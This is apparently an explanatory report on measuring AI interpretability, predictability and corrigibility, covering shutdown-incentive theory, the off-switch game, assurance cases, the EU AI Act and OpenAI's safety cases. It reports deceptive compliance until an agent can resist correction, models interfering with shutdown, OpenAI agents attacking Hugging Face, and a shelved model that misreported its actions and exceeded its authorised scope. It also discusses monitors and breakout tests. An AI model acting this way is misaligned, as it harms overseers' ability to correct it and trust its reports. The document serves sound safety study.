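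The agents' leading method beat the unmodified model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the fault, the corrected models did better on almost every fault. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because fixes the agents developed against a single test didn't generalise.

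Evidence that the fixes caused no new faults is weaker. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability, but on 200 questions a score typically has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points either way. A method failed the check only if its whole interval lay below the original model's, so the check would miss drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. On a test of following precise instructions, scores fell for all ten fixes, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop could be chance, but if a rise and a fall were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The ten results aren't independent, since they share questions and in some cases models, so the true odds are less extreme. Still, the results suggest that the fixes made models worse at following instructions, which may make them harder to correct the next time.

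Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger system. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations covering the ten faults. After Anthropic's full training, the released version scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this score, so some of the early version's gain may be specific to those conversations.

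The researchers didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would usually do next, so an operator would still need to repeat the tests after every update. They also chose faults for which good tests already existed. The results are therefore encouraging for faults that people can already recognise and measure.

### Conditions for a machine that doesn't resist

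The machines discussed so far have had no influence on whether a correction succeeds. To study machines that might have some influence, Soares and colleagues considered an agent that chooses its actions to maximise a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. They set five conditions that the function should meet if the agent has a shutdown button. This table lists the conditions beside tests that an engineer might use to look for violations in an AI agent.

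| Condition on the utility function | A possible test |
|---|---|
| It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button | Send stop commands at random moments, including just before a long task ends |
| It gives no incentive to prevent a press | Leave the stop program where the agent could edit it |
| It gives no incentive to cause a press | Set an impossible task and check whether the agent provokes a shutdown |
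| It gives an incentive to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | Stop the agent after it has started other programs, and count those still running |
| Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal | Compare its work with and without the button |

These conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose a delivery agent scores 100 for a full day's work and c for shutting down when staff press its shutdown button, which they have a 20% chance of doing. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2c, or 80 + 0.2c. If it blocks the button and loses one point of work by doing so, it scores 99, so blocking is better whenever c is below 95. If c is above 100, the agent does better by making sure someone presses the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

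Setting c to exactly 100 makes the agent indifferent to the button and removes both incentives. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. In their informal definition, Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible system to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. An engineer can test this by disconnecting the stop program and recording whether the agent tells anyone.

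The conditions concern incentives, while tests only show behaviour. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offered a definition based on behaviour, which makes it easier to test. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, meaning that it and any agents it has created shut down whenever the person asks.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever stopping would be better than letting the agent continue, given what she knows.
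- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on average.

The condition on caution rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, an agent could become the only system that can open the warehouse's fire doors, and the person would then be right not to stop it.

Carey and Everitt proved that an agent with all three properties will, on average, benefit the person or at least do no harm. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent stops. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as if the agent always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping does no harm.

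They write obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

where H = 0 means that the person requests a shutdown and S = 0 that the agent shuts down. The "do" means that somebody sets the request from outside, whether or not the person would have made it. Without it, an agent could qualify just by preventing requests. Consider a chatbot that its developers trained to keep people talking, and that persuades every user not to leave. Its log contains no refused requests because it contains no requests at all. To measure obedience, the engineer should therefore issue stop commands at times picked at random by a program, instead of relying on those that operators happened to give.

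Vigilance depends on the operator as well as the machine, so a result for one supervisor may not apply to another. In the robot's chain of corrections, the probability of noticing the fault and acting in time is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The proof requires vigilance and obedience with a probability of 1, which no number of trials can establish.

The definition also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person wouldn't ask it to stop if the overall result is good enough.

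### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a positive reason to let people switch it off. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the operator never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

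Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4, so it is worth waiting for an operator who is wrong a quarter of the time but not for one who is wrong half the time.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. When acting is better than switching off, the robot should wait only if the operator's error rate, e, is below the probability that the action is bad, 1 − p.

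| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | The robot waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 − 10e | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting for a perfect operator, and does worse by waiting for one who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in their general model too, a robot certain of the person's preferences will reliably defer only if the person is perfectly rational. Not deferring is sometimes reasonable. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

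However, a machine can be certain and wrong. Suppose the robot's estimate is 0.99 when the true probability is 0.60, and the operator errs 5% of the time. The robot acts because it calculates a 1% chance that it is wrong, which is lower than the operator's error rate. It therefore ignores her when her correction would be most useful, and its action is worth 2 on average when waiting would have been worth 5.5.

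*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Language models don't necessarily maximise a well-defined quantity, but the game suggests a useful test. An engineer can tell an AI agent that its operator is often mistaken, or give it strong evidence that its plan is right, and check whether it still stops on command.

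Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design in which deference doesn't depend on the machine's uncertainty. The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Because the task comes last, even an agent that is certain its action is good would wait for the person's decision.

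The proof applies to an agent that has these objectives, but training may reproduce them only approximately. Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning. Relying on this guarantee therefore requires measuring those errors, and nobody has a direct way to do that for a large language model.

### Why compliance in tests isn't enough

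An agent that would resist correction has a good reason to comply until it is able to resist. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that follows its programmers' intended goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Until then, its behaviour could be identical to that of an agent that never resists.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent is of this kind. She sends 300 stop commands in a setting where resistance is impossible, and the agent obeys them all. Either kind of agent would have done so, so her estimate should stay at 10%. The 3/n rule lets her conclude that the agent disobeys fewer than 1% of commands, but only in conditions like those of the test.

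An engineer learns more from a test if the agent has a real opportunity to resist. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is a kind that resists correction, and that such an agent would resist in half of the tests. Five independent tests without resistance would then reduce her estimate to about 0.3%. That calculation fails if the agent recognises the tests and complies for that reason. It also depends on the figure of one half, which is a guess. In published experiments, some language models have interfered with shutdown so that they could finish a task.

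Failures are more informative than passes. One clear case of an agent editing the program meant to shut it down shows that it can resist, but a long run of compliance doesn't show what it would do with more access or ability. Testers should therefore repeat the tests whenever the agent gains either.

Engineers can also make the result matter less by keeping the means of correction out of the agent's reach. If the stop command cuts the power to the computer from outside, the operator doesn't need the agent's cooperation. This works well for the warehouse robot and for an agent that runs on a single isolated computer, but less well for an agent that can start programs on other people's computers, since those programs may keep running after the power goes off.

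Proving from an agent's code that it will not resist correction is no easier in general. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. The question becomes manageable over a limited number of steps, as it does for other programs.

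### Operators who give bad corrections

A machine that accepts every correction also accepts bad ones. A thief could order the robot to stop while he empties its crates, and a manager under pressure could have the maker remove the rule about slowing down near people. Nayebi states the general point as a theorem that, in his version of the off-switch game, an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average, or do good on average without being corrigible.

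One reply is to restrict who can correct the machine. In *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal led by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, the agent obeys a command only after checking that it comes from an authorised operator who is not being coerced. This would deal with the thief, but if the robot wrongly rejects 2% of genuine commands, the 0.99 in the chain of corrections falls to 0.97. That drop is too large for an emergency stop. Anyone in the aisle should be able to press the button, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. Changes to the robot's program are less urgent and can do much more damage, so the maker can reasonably require two people to approve each one and keep a record of it.

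Authorisation doesn't protect people when an authorised operator wants to misuse the machine. A corrigible machine can still refuse some orders, because accepting shutdown and modification doesn't require it to carry out every order. An AI agent could decline to write a threatening letter and still stop when its operator tells it to. But an operator who can modify the agent can also train it to stop refusing, so refusal protects people only from operators without that access.

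A machine that also resisted modification would protect its values from bad operators, but good operators would be unable to correct its errors. Russell's proposal gives the example of a robot that has learned to relieve human suffering, and that ignores its operators' latest command and travels to a distant humanitarian crisis. Its motive might be admirable, but if it had misjudged the crisis or learned a subtly wrong idea of suffering, nobody could correct it. Until engineers can measure a machine's judgement well enough to rely on it, the better protection against bad operators is probably to limit each operator's powers and hold them legally responsible.

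The engineer can test those limits much as she tests the stop button. She can have someone without authority try to change the robot's program, have one authorised person try to make a change that requires two people, and count how often each attempt succeeds. She should report the results alongside the rate at which the robot accepts genuine corrections, since a maker can easily improve either figure by making the other worse.

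## Combining the measurements into evidence

An assessor deciding whether to approve the warehouse robot receives results in several units. She may have a driver's forecasting score, the number of floor plans that shift leaders matched to the robot's records, and a bound on how often the stop button fails. No formula converts these into a verdict. She can check the robot against a list of required features, set out the results as a written argument, or do both.

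### Checking that a feature exists

IEEE 7001 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, from robot toys to software that recommends loans. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and the published standard may word some requirements differently. The draft sets separate scales for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most a system can achieve). Here are two of the scales for robots, in shortened form.

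| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
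| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

For the public, a robot reaches level 1 by identifying itself as a machine and level 2 by also giving information about the data it collects. Certifiers need at least documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system, and at higher levels they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests. The scale for lawyers starts with certified quality management and goes on to an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance processes, and full audit trails.

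The levels for investigators are cumulative. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps a timestamped log of its readings, commands and movements, and saves a reason for every stop and detour, all in a format its maker invented. Saving reasons is a level 4 feature, but the robot stays at level 2 because level 3 requires the log to follow an outside standard. The levels for users aren't cumulative, so a maker can supply the simulation without the manual.

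The drafting group turned transparency into a series of thresholds because it isn't a physical quantity like energy consumption. At each threshold, the assessor only has to decide whether the required property is demonstrably present.

This makes the checks cheap and easy to repeat. Two assessors who open the same log should agree on whether it contains time stamps, and an auditor can repeat the check five years later without recruiting a panel of shift leaders. Makers can also use the levels before they build anything. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional company designing a cleaning robot for hospitals. The company aims for level 3 for accident investigators and records that it doesn't need levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Some features are also necessary however well people understand the machine, since even a skilled investigator can't reconstruct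 a collision if nothing recorded it.

However, a machine can have the feature without being transparent. If the warehouse robot answered "a pedestrian was in my path" to every question, it would still have a working "why did you just do that?" function. The draft's definition of transparency excludes this robot because information must be honest and meaningful to its recipient. But an assessor who only checks that the function exists won't discover that the answers are false. She would need the test in which an engineer removes the named pedestrian from the saved readings and replays them.

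RoboTED, another of the paper's fictional examples, is a talking teddy bear. Its risk assessment notes that a child may come to believe the bear cares for them. The bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because its maker supplies a manual that explains this risk to parents and an online guide for parents and children, and neither level requires anyone to check what the child believes after reading the guide.

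A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a good manual but no log would comply. Winfield and colleagues say that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and ask for the level reached for each group, with the evidence. A buyer can use that list to rule out machines that lack an essential feature, then test whether the features work in the rest.

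### Writing the argument down

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries and describe safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

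The case starts with a claim that specifies the machine, its use and the standard it must meet. The evidence consists of test results, inspections and records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. A good case also lists specific doubts, including unresolved ones, and the conditions under which the claim lapses.

Suppose the robot's maker claims this about the network version: "On day shifts in the current layout, experienced forklift drivers can share the aisles with the robot, and it will make no more than one dangerous move a year that nobody stops in time." Suppose also that the robot's records have passed the tests in the interpretability requirement, and that drivers reported six dangerous moves last year. The case might then look like this.

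| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main doubt | The step lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers can usually foresee a stop | One driver's forecasts on 200 recordings were 60% better than the base rate | Other drivers may do worse, especially while driving | The shelves move, the network changes or new drivers start |
| Staff can usually halt the robot in time | 200 presses of the button without a failure, and an estimated 0.85 chance that staff notice a fault and stop the robot in time | Planted faults may be easier to notice than real ones | Someone alters the button, brakes or radio link, or staff skip the daily test |
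| The maker can find and remove the cause of a fault | Records that passed their tests, and fixes that held 80% of the time | The tests used only scenes with a single likely cause | The maker installs a new version |

The argument is that a driver who foresees a stop keeps her distance. If the robot makes a dangerous move anyway, staff halt it about 85% of the time, and the maker then removes the cause so that the move doesn't recur. With six dangerous moves a year, staff would fail to stop about 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 of them, which is just within the claimed limit.

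But the 0.85 chance of stopping the robot in time assumes that staff notice 90% of faults. The test planted only 50 faults, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 79%. The chance of stopping the robot in time would then be about 0.74, and about 1.5 dangerous moves a year would go unstopped, so the assessor shouldn't accept the claim yet. If the maker slowed the robot at crossings and this cut dangerous moves to three a year, about 0.8 a year would be expected to go unstopped even if staff noticed only 79% of faults. The assessor could then approve the robot on condition that it keeps to the lower speed and that drivers go on reporting dangerous moves, since a single year's count could be low by luck.

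The claim covers forklift drivers but not pedestrians, whom the scanner can miss when they crouch. To extend the claim to pedestrians, the maker would need new evidence about detection and probably a second scanner mounted lower.

Results can also share a weakness. The driver's forecasts and the tests of the records both went well, but both used recordings from day shifts. An assessor therefore can't count them as independent of each other, or as evidence that the robot can be trusted at night.

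Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to prove mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world. It wants a safety case to be a clear, checkable argument, ideally for an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Such a limit is no more reliable than the least reliable figure used to calculate it, as in the example of the robot's noticing rate.

Assurance cases can fail when the people who write them already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those involved had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. It is therefore worth paying someone outside the project to look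 for reasons the claim might be false.

### How a change in one property affects the others

The rows of the robot's case depend on one another, most clearly where interpretability helps with correction. The robot detours around pallets wrapped in foil. If a probe and an intervention show that its network treats the reflections as a person, the maker knows to collect recordings of foil for the training data. Otherwise, she has to guess what to add and may need several attempts.

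Interpretability can also make correction less likely. In the experiments with apartment prices, people who saw a model's calculation were sometimes worse at noticing its mistakes. Winfield and colleagues list over-confidence among the risks of adding explanations. If showing staff the robot's reasons lowered the share of faults they notice from 0.90 to 0.80, the chance of stopping the robot in time would fall from 0.85 to 0.75, even if everyone found the explanations helpful.

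A correction makes earlier forecasts out of date, though an engineer can sometimes limit how far. Suppose a driver names the controller's next action correctly in 98% of situations, and a new version of the network chooses a different action in 1% of them. If she forecasts as before, she can only be wrong about the new version where she was already wrong or where the action has changed, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of changed actions = 2% + 1% = 3%

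This is reassuring about the robot's next action, but much less so about its behaviour two seconds ahead. The robot makes 20 choices in two seconds, so if 1% of its choices change, as many as 20% of two-second periods could contain a changed one. The real figure is probably far lower, because changed choices tend to come in runs, but the engineer has to test the new version to find out. She should also test the changed situations separately, because a driver who has learned that the robot swings wide around foil may be in its way on the first day that it doesn't.

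The robot's weights are frozen, but a maker might want the network to keep learning in the warehouse. A supervisor could then mark an action as wrong in the afternoon and have a corrected robot the next morning, instead of waiting up to ten working days for a new version. But if each night's learning changed another 1% of the network's actions, up to 9% would have changed after nine nights, and the formula would guarantee only 89% correct forecasts, below a pass mark of 90%. The drivers would have to repeat their test about once a week. They would also learn the robot's new behavior between tests, so the true figure might stay well above the guarantee.

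Continued learning can also make correction harder, because later learning may undo a fix. The maker could get some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by collecting the supervisor's corrections and releasing a tested version every month. The drivers would then know when to expect a change, and the operator could go back to an old version.

### Why a single index hides failures

Averaging a machine's scores for interpretability, predictability and corrigibility can hide a complete lack of one of them. Buyers often have to rank machines, and someone may suggest using this average, with each property scored from 0 to 1. The sealed robot with the rule table, which nobody can stop or change, might score 0.95 for interpretability, 0.98 for predictability and 0 for corrigibility, an average of 0.64. A robot that scored 0.64 on all three would get the same average, although people could stop it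 at least some of the time.

Raising the pass mark doesn't solve this. If a property has weight w in the index and the machine scores m on it and 1 on everything else, then

index = 1 − w(1 − m)

If the three properties are weighted equally, a machine that fails one completely can still score 0.67 overall. To ensure that no passing machine scores below 0.9 on any property, the buyer would need a pass mark of 0.967. The buyer would then reject a machine that scores 0.95 on all three properties and accept one that scores 1, 1 and 0.91.

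Multiplying the scores correctly gives the sealed robot a 0, but it also ranks a robot with scores of 1, 1 and 0.7 (product 0.70) above one with 0.88 on all three (product 0.68). Using the lowest score as the index still gives the sealed robot a 0, and it ranks the robot with 0.88 on all three higher. This works only if the three scores are comparable, and they usually aren't. A score of 0.9 could mean 90 of 100 floor plans matched on one measure and a 90% chance of stopping on another, where a 10% failure rate is far more serious.

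An index might still help a buyer choose among machines that have already met a separate safety threshold for each property. Each property may need more than one threshold. For example, corrigibility includes being easy to stop and easy to modify, and the network version of the robot is easy to stop but hard to modify.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets separate requirements for high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, credit decisions and law enforcement, as well as AI that performs a safety function in certain products. Three of the Act's articles correspond roughly to interpretability, predictability and corrigibility.

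Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and any changes the provider planned in advance.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

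Article 15 requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. Systems that keep learning after sale need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later learning. The consistency requirement comes closest to predictability, but the article doesn't require that anyone be able to forecast what the system will do.

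None of the three articles sets a number, so an engineer still has to decide what counts as transparent enough or appropriately accurate for her system. Harmonised standards could help her, but the first one for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, instead covers the quality management that Article 17 requires, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. Good management procedures make careful testing more likely, but a provider could have them and still sell a system that nobody can interpret.

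The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standard 18229, with one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. The European Commission doesn't appear to have published a reference to either part by early December 2026, so neither yet gives a provider a presumption of conformity. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, late November 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how standards bodies produce these standards.

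The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives delays in setting up national authorities as another reason. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says the amending law of July 2026 left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

| High-risk systems | Date the requirements apply |
|---|---|
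| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under listed EU product laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear, so providers shouldn't expect another extension. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of a trained system would want to know whether retraining the network counts as a significant change.

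The warehouse robot is treated differently because the amending law moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act applies its high-risk requirements directly to products in Section A, but relies mainly on sectoral laws for those in Section B. EUROGIP concludes that a machine manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. However, Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that any AI requirements the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation must reflect the Act's key obligations for high-risk systems. The robot's maker would therefore be wise to use Articles 13 to 15 as a guide to what those requirements might be.

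### Safety cases at an AI developer

Most of the recent public detail on how AI developers use such evidence comes from OpenAI, which changed its procedures after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

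OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further, proposing that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for results, and frontier models are the most capable ones. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

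OpenAI's training guidelines contain most of the parts of an assurance case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would review training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and measure whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. The programs that grade a model wouldn't see its written reasoning, so that training wouldn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Developers would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, and a monitor could pause a run automatically. Staff would also write down in advance how a run might go wrong, which is a way of collecting doubts. The guidelines cover only training, so a developer would need a further argument before releasing the model.

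The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the proposal but doubted that following all of it would make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. He also wanted an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. The same rule would suit the warehouse, because a log of collisions alone leaves out the dangerous moves that somebody stopped in time, and so doesn't record how often safety depended on the stop button.

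That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. It would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

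Both faults weaken the other evidence in a safety case. An operator who relies on a model's account of its own actions will miss some of the faults she should correct, and forecasts made for one set of tools don't cover tools the model adds on its own. The comparison with the previous model also made the decision easier, because a developer can see that a model has become less honest without knowing how honest it has to be. But the comparison is a weak basis for approving a model, since a new version could match its predecessor and still be unsafe. Jain's account, as reported, included no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would shelve another model with similar results. The company hopes to train more models from the same base.

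By November, OpenAI reported that safety cases had become part of its process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. Once a model has wider access, the safety case depends more on the model's own behaviour.

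*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that OpenAI can now stop output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. The control sits in the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project to shut itself down. This is the same principle as wiring the robot's button straight to the brakes. However, an agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions before it stopped.

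A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive for it.
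- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. If models had made three attempts and monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each, OpenAI would have had a one in eight chance of catching none of them. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. thezvi approves of the assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

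OpenAI has since proposed that developers should have to produce such evidence, showing that their safeguards are adequate, whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. For the first level, the evidence would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

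Perplexity would determine when a developer has to make its case, so a poor measure could let a dangerous model avoid review. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next level. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them.
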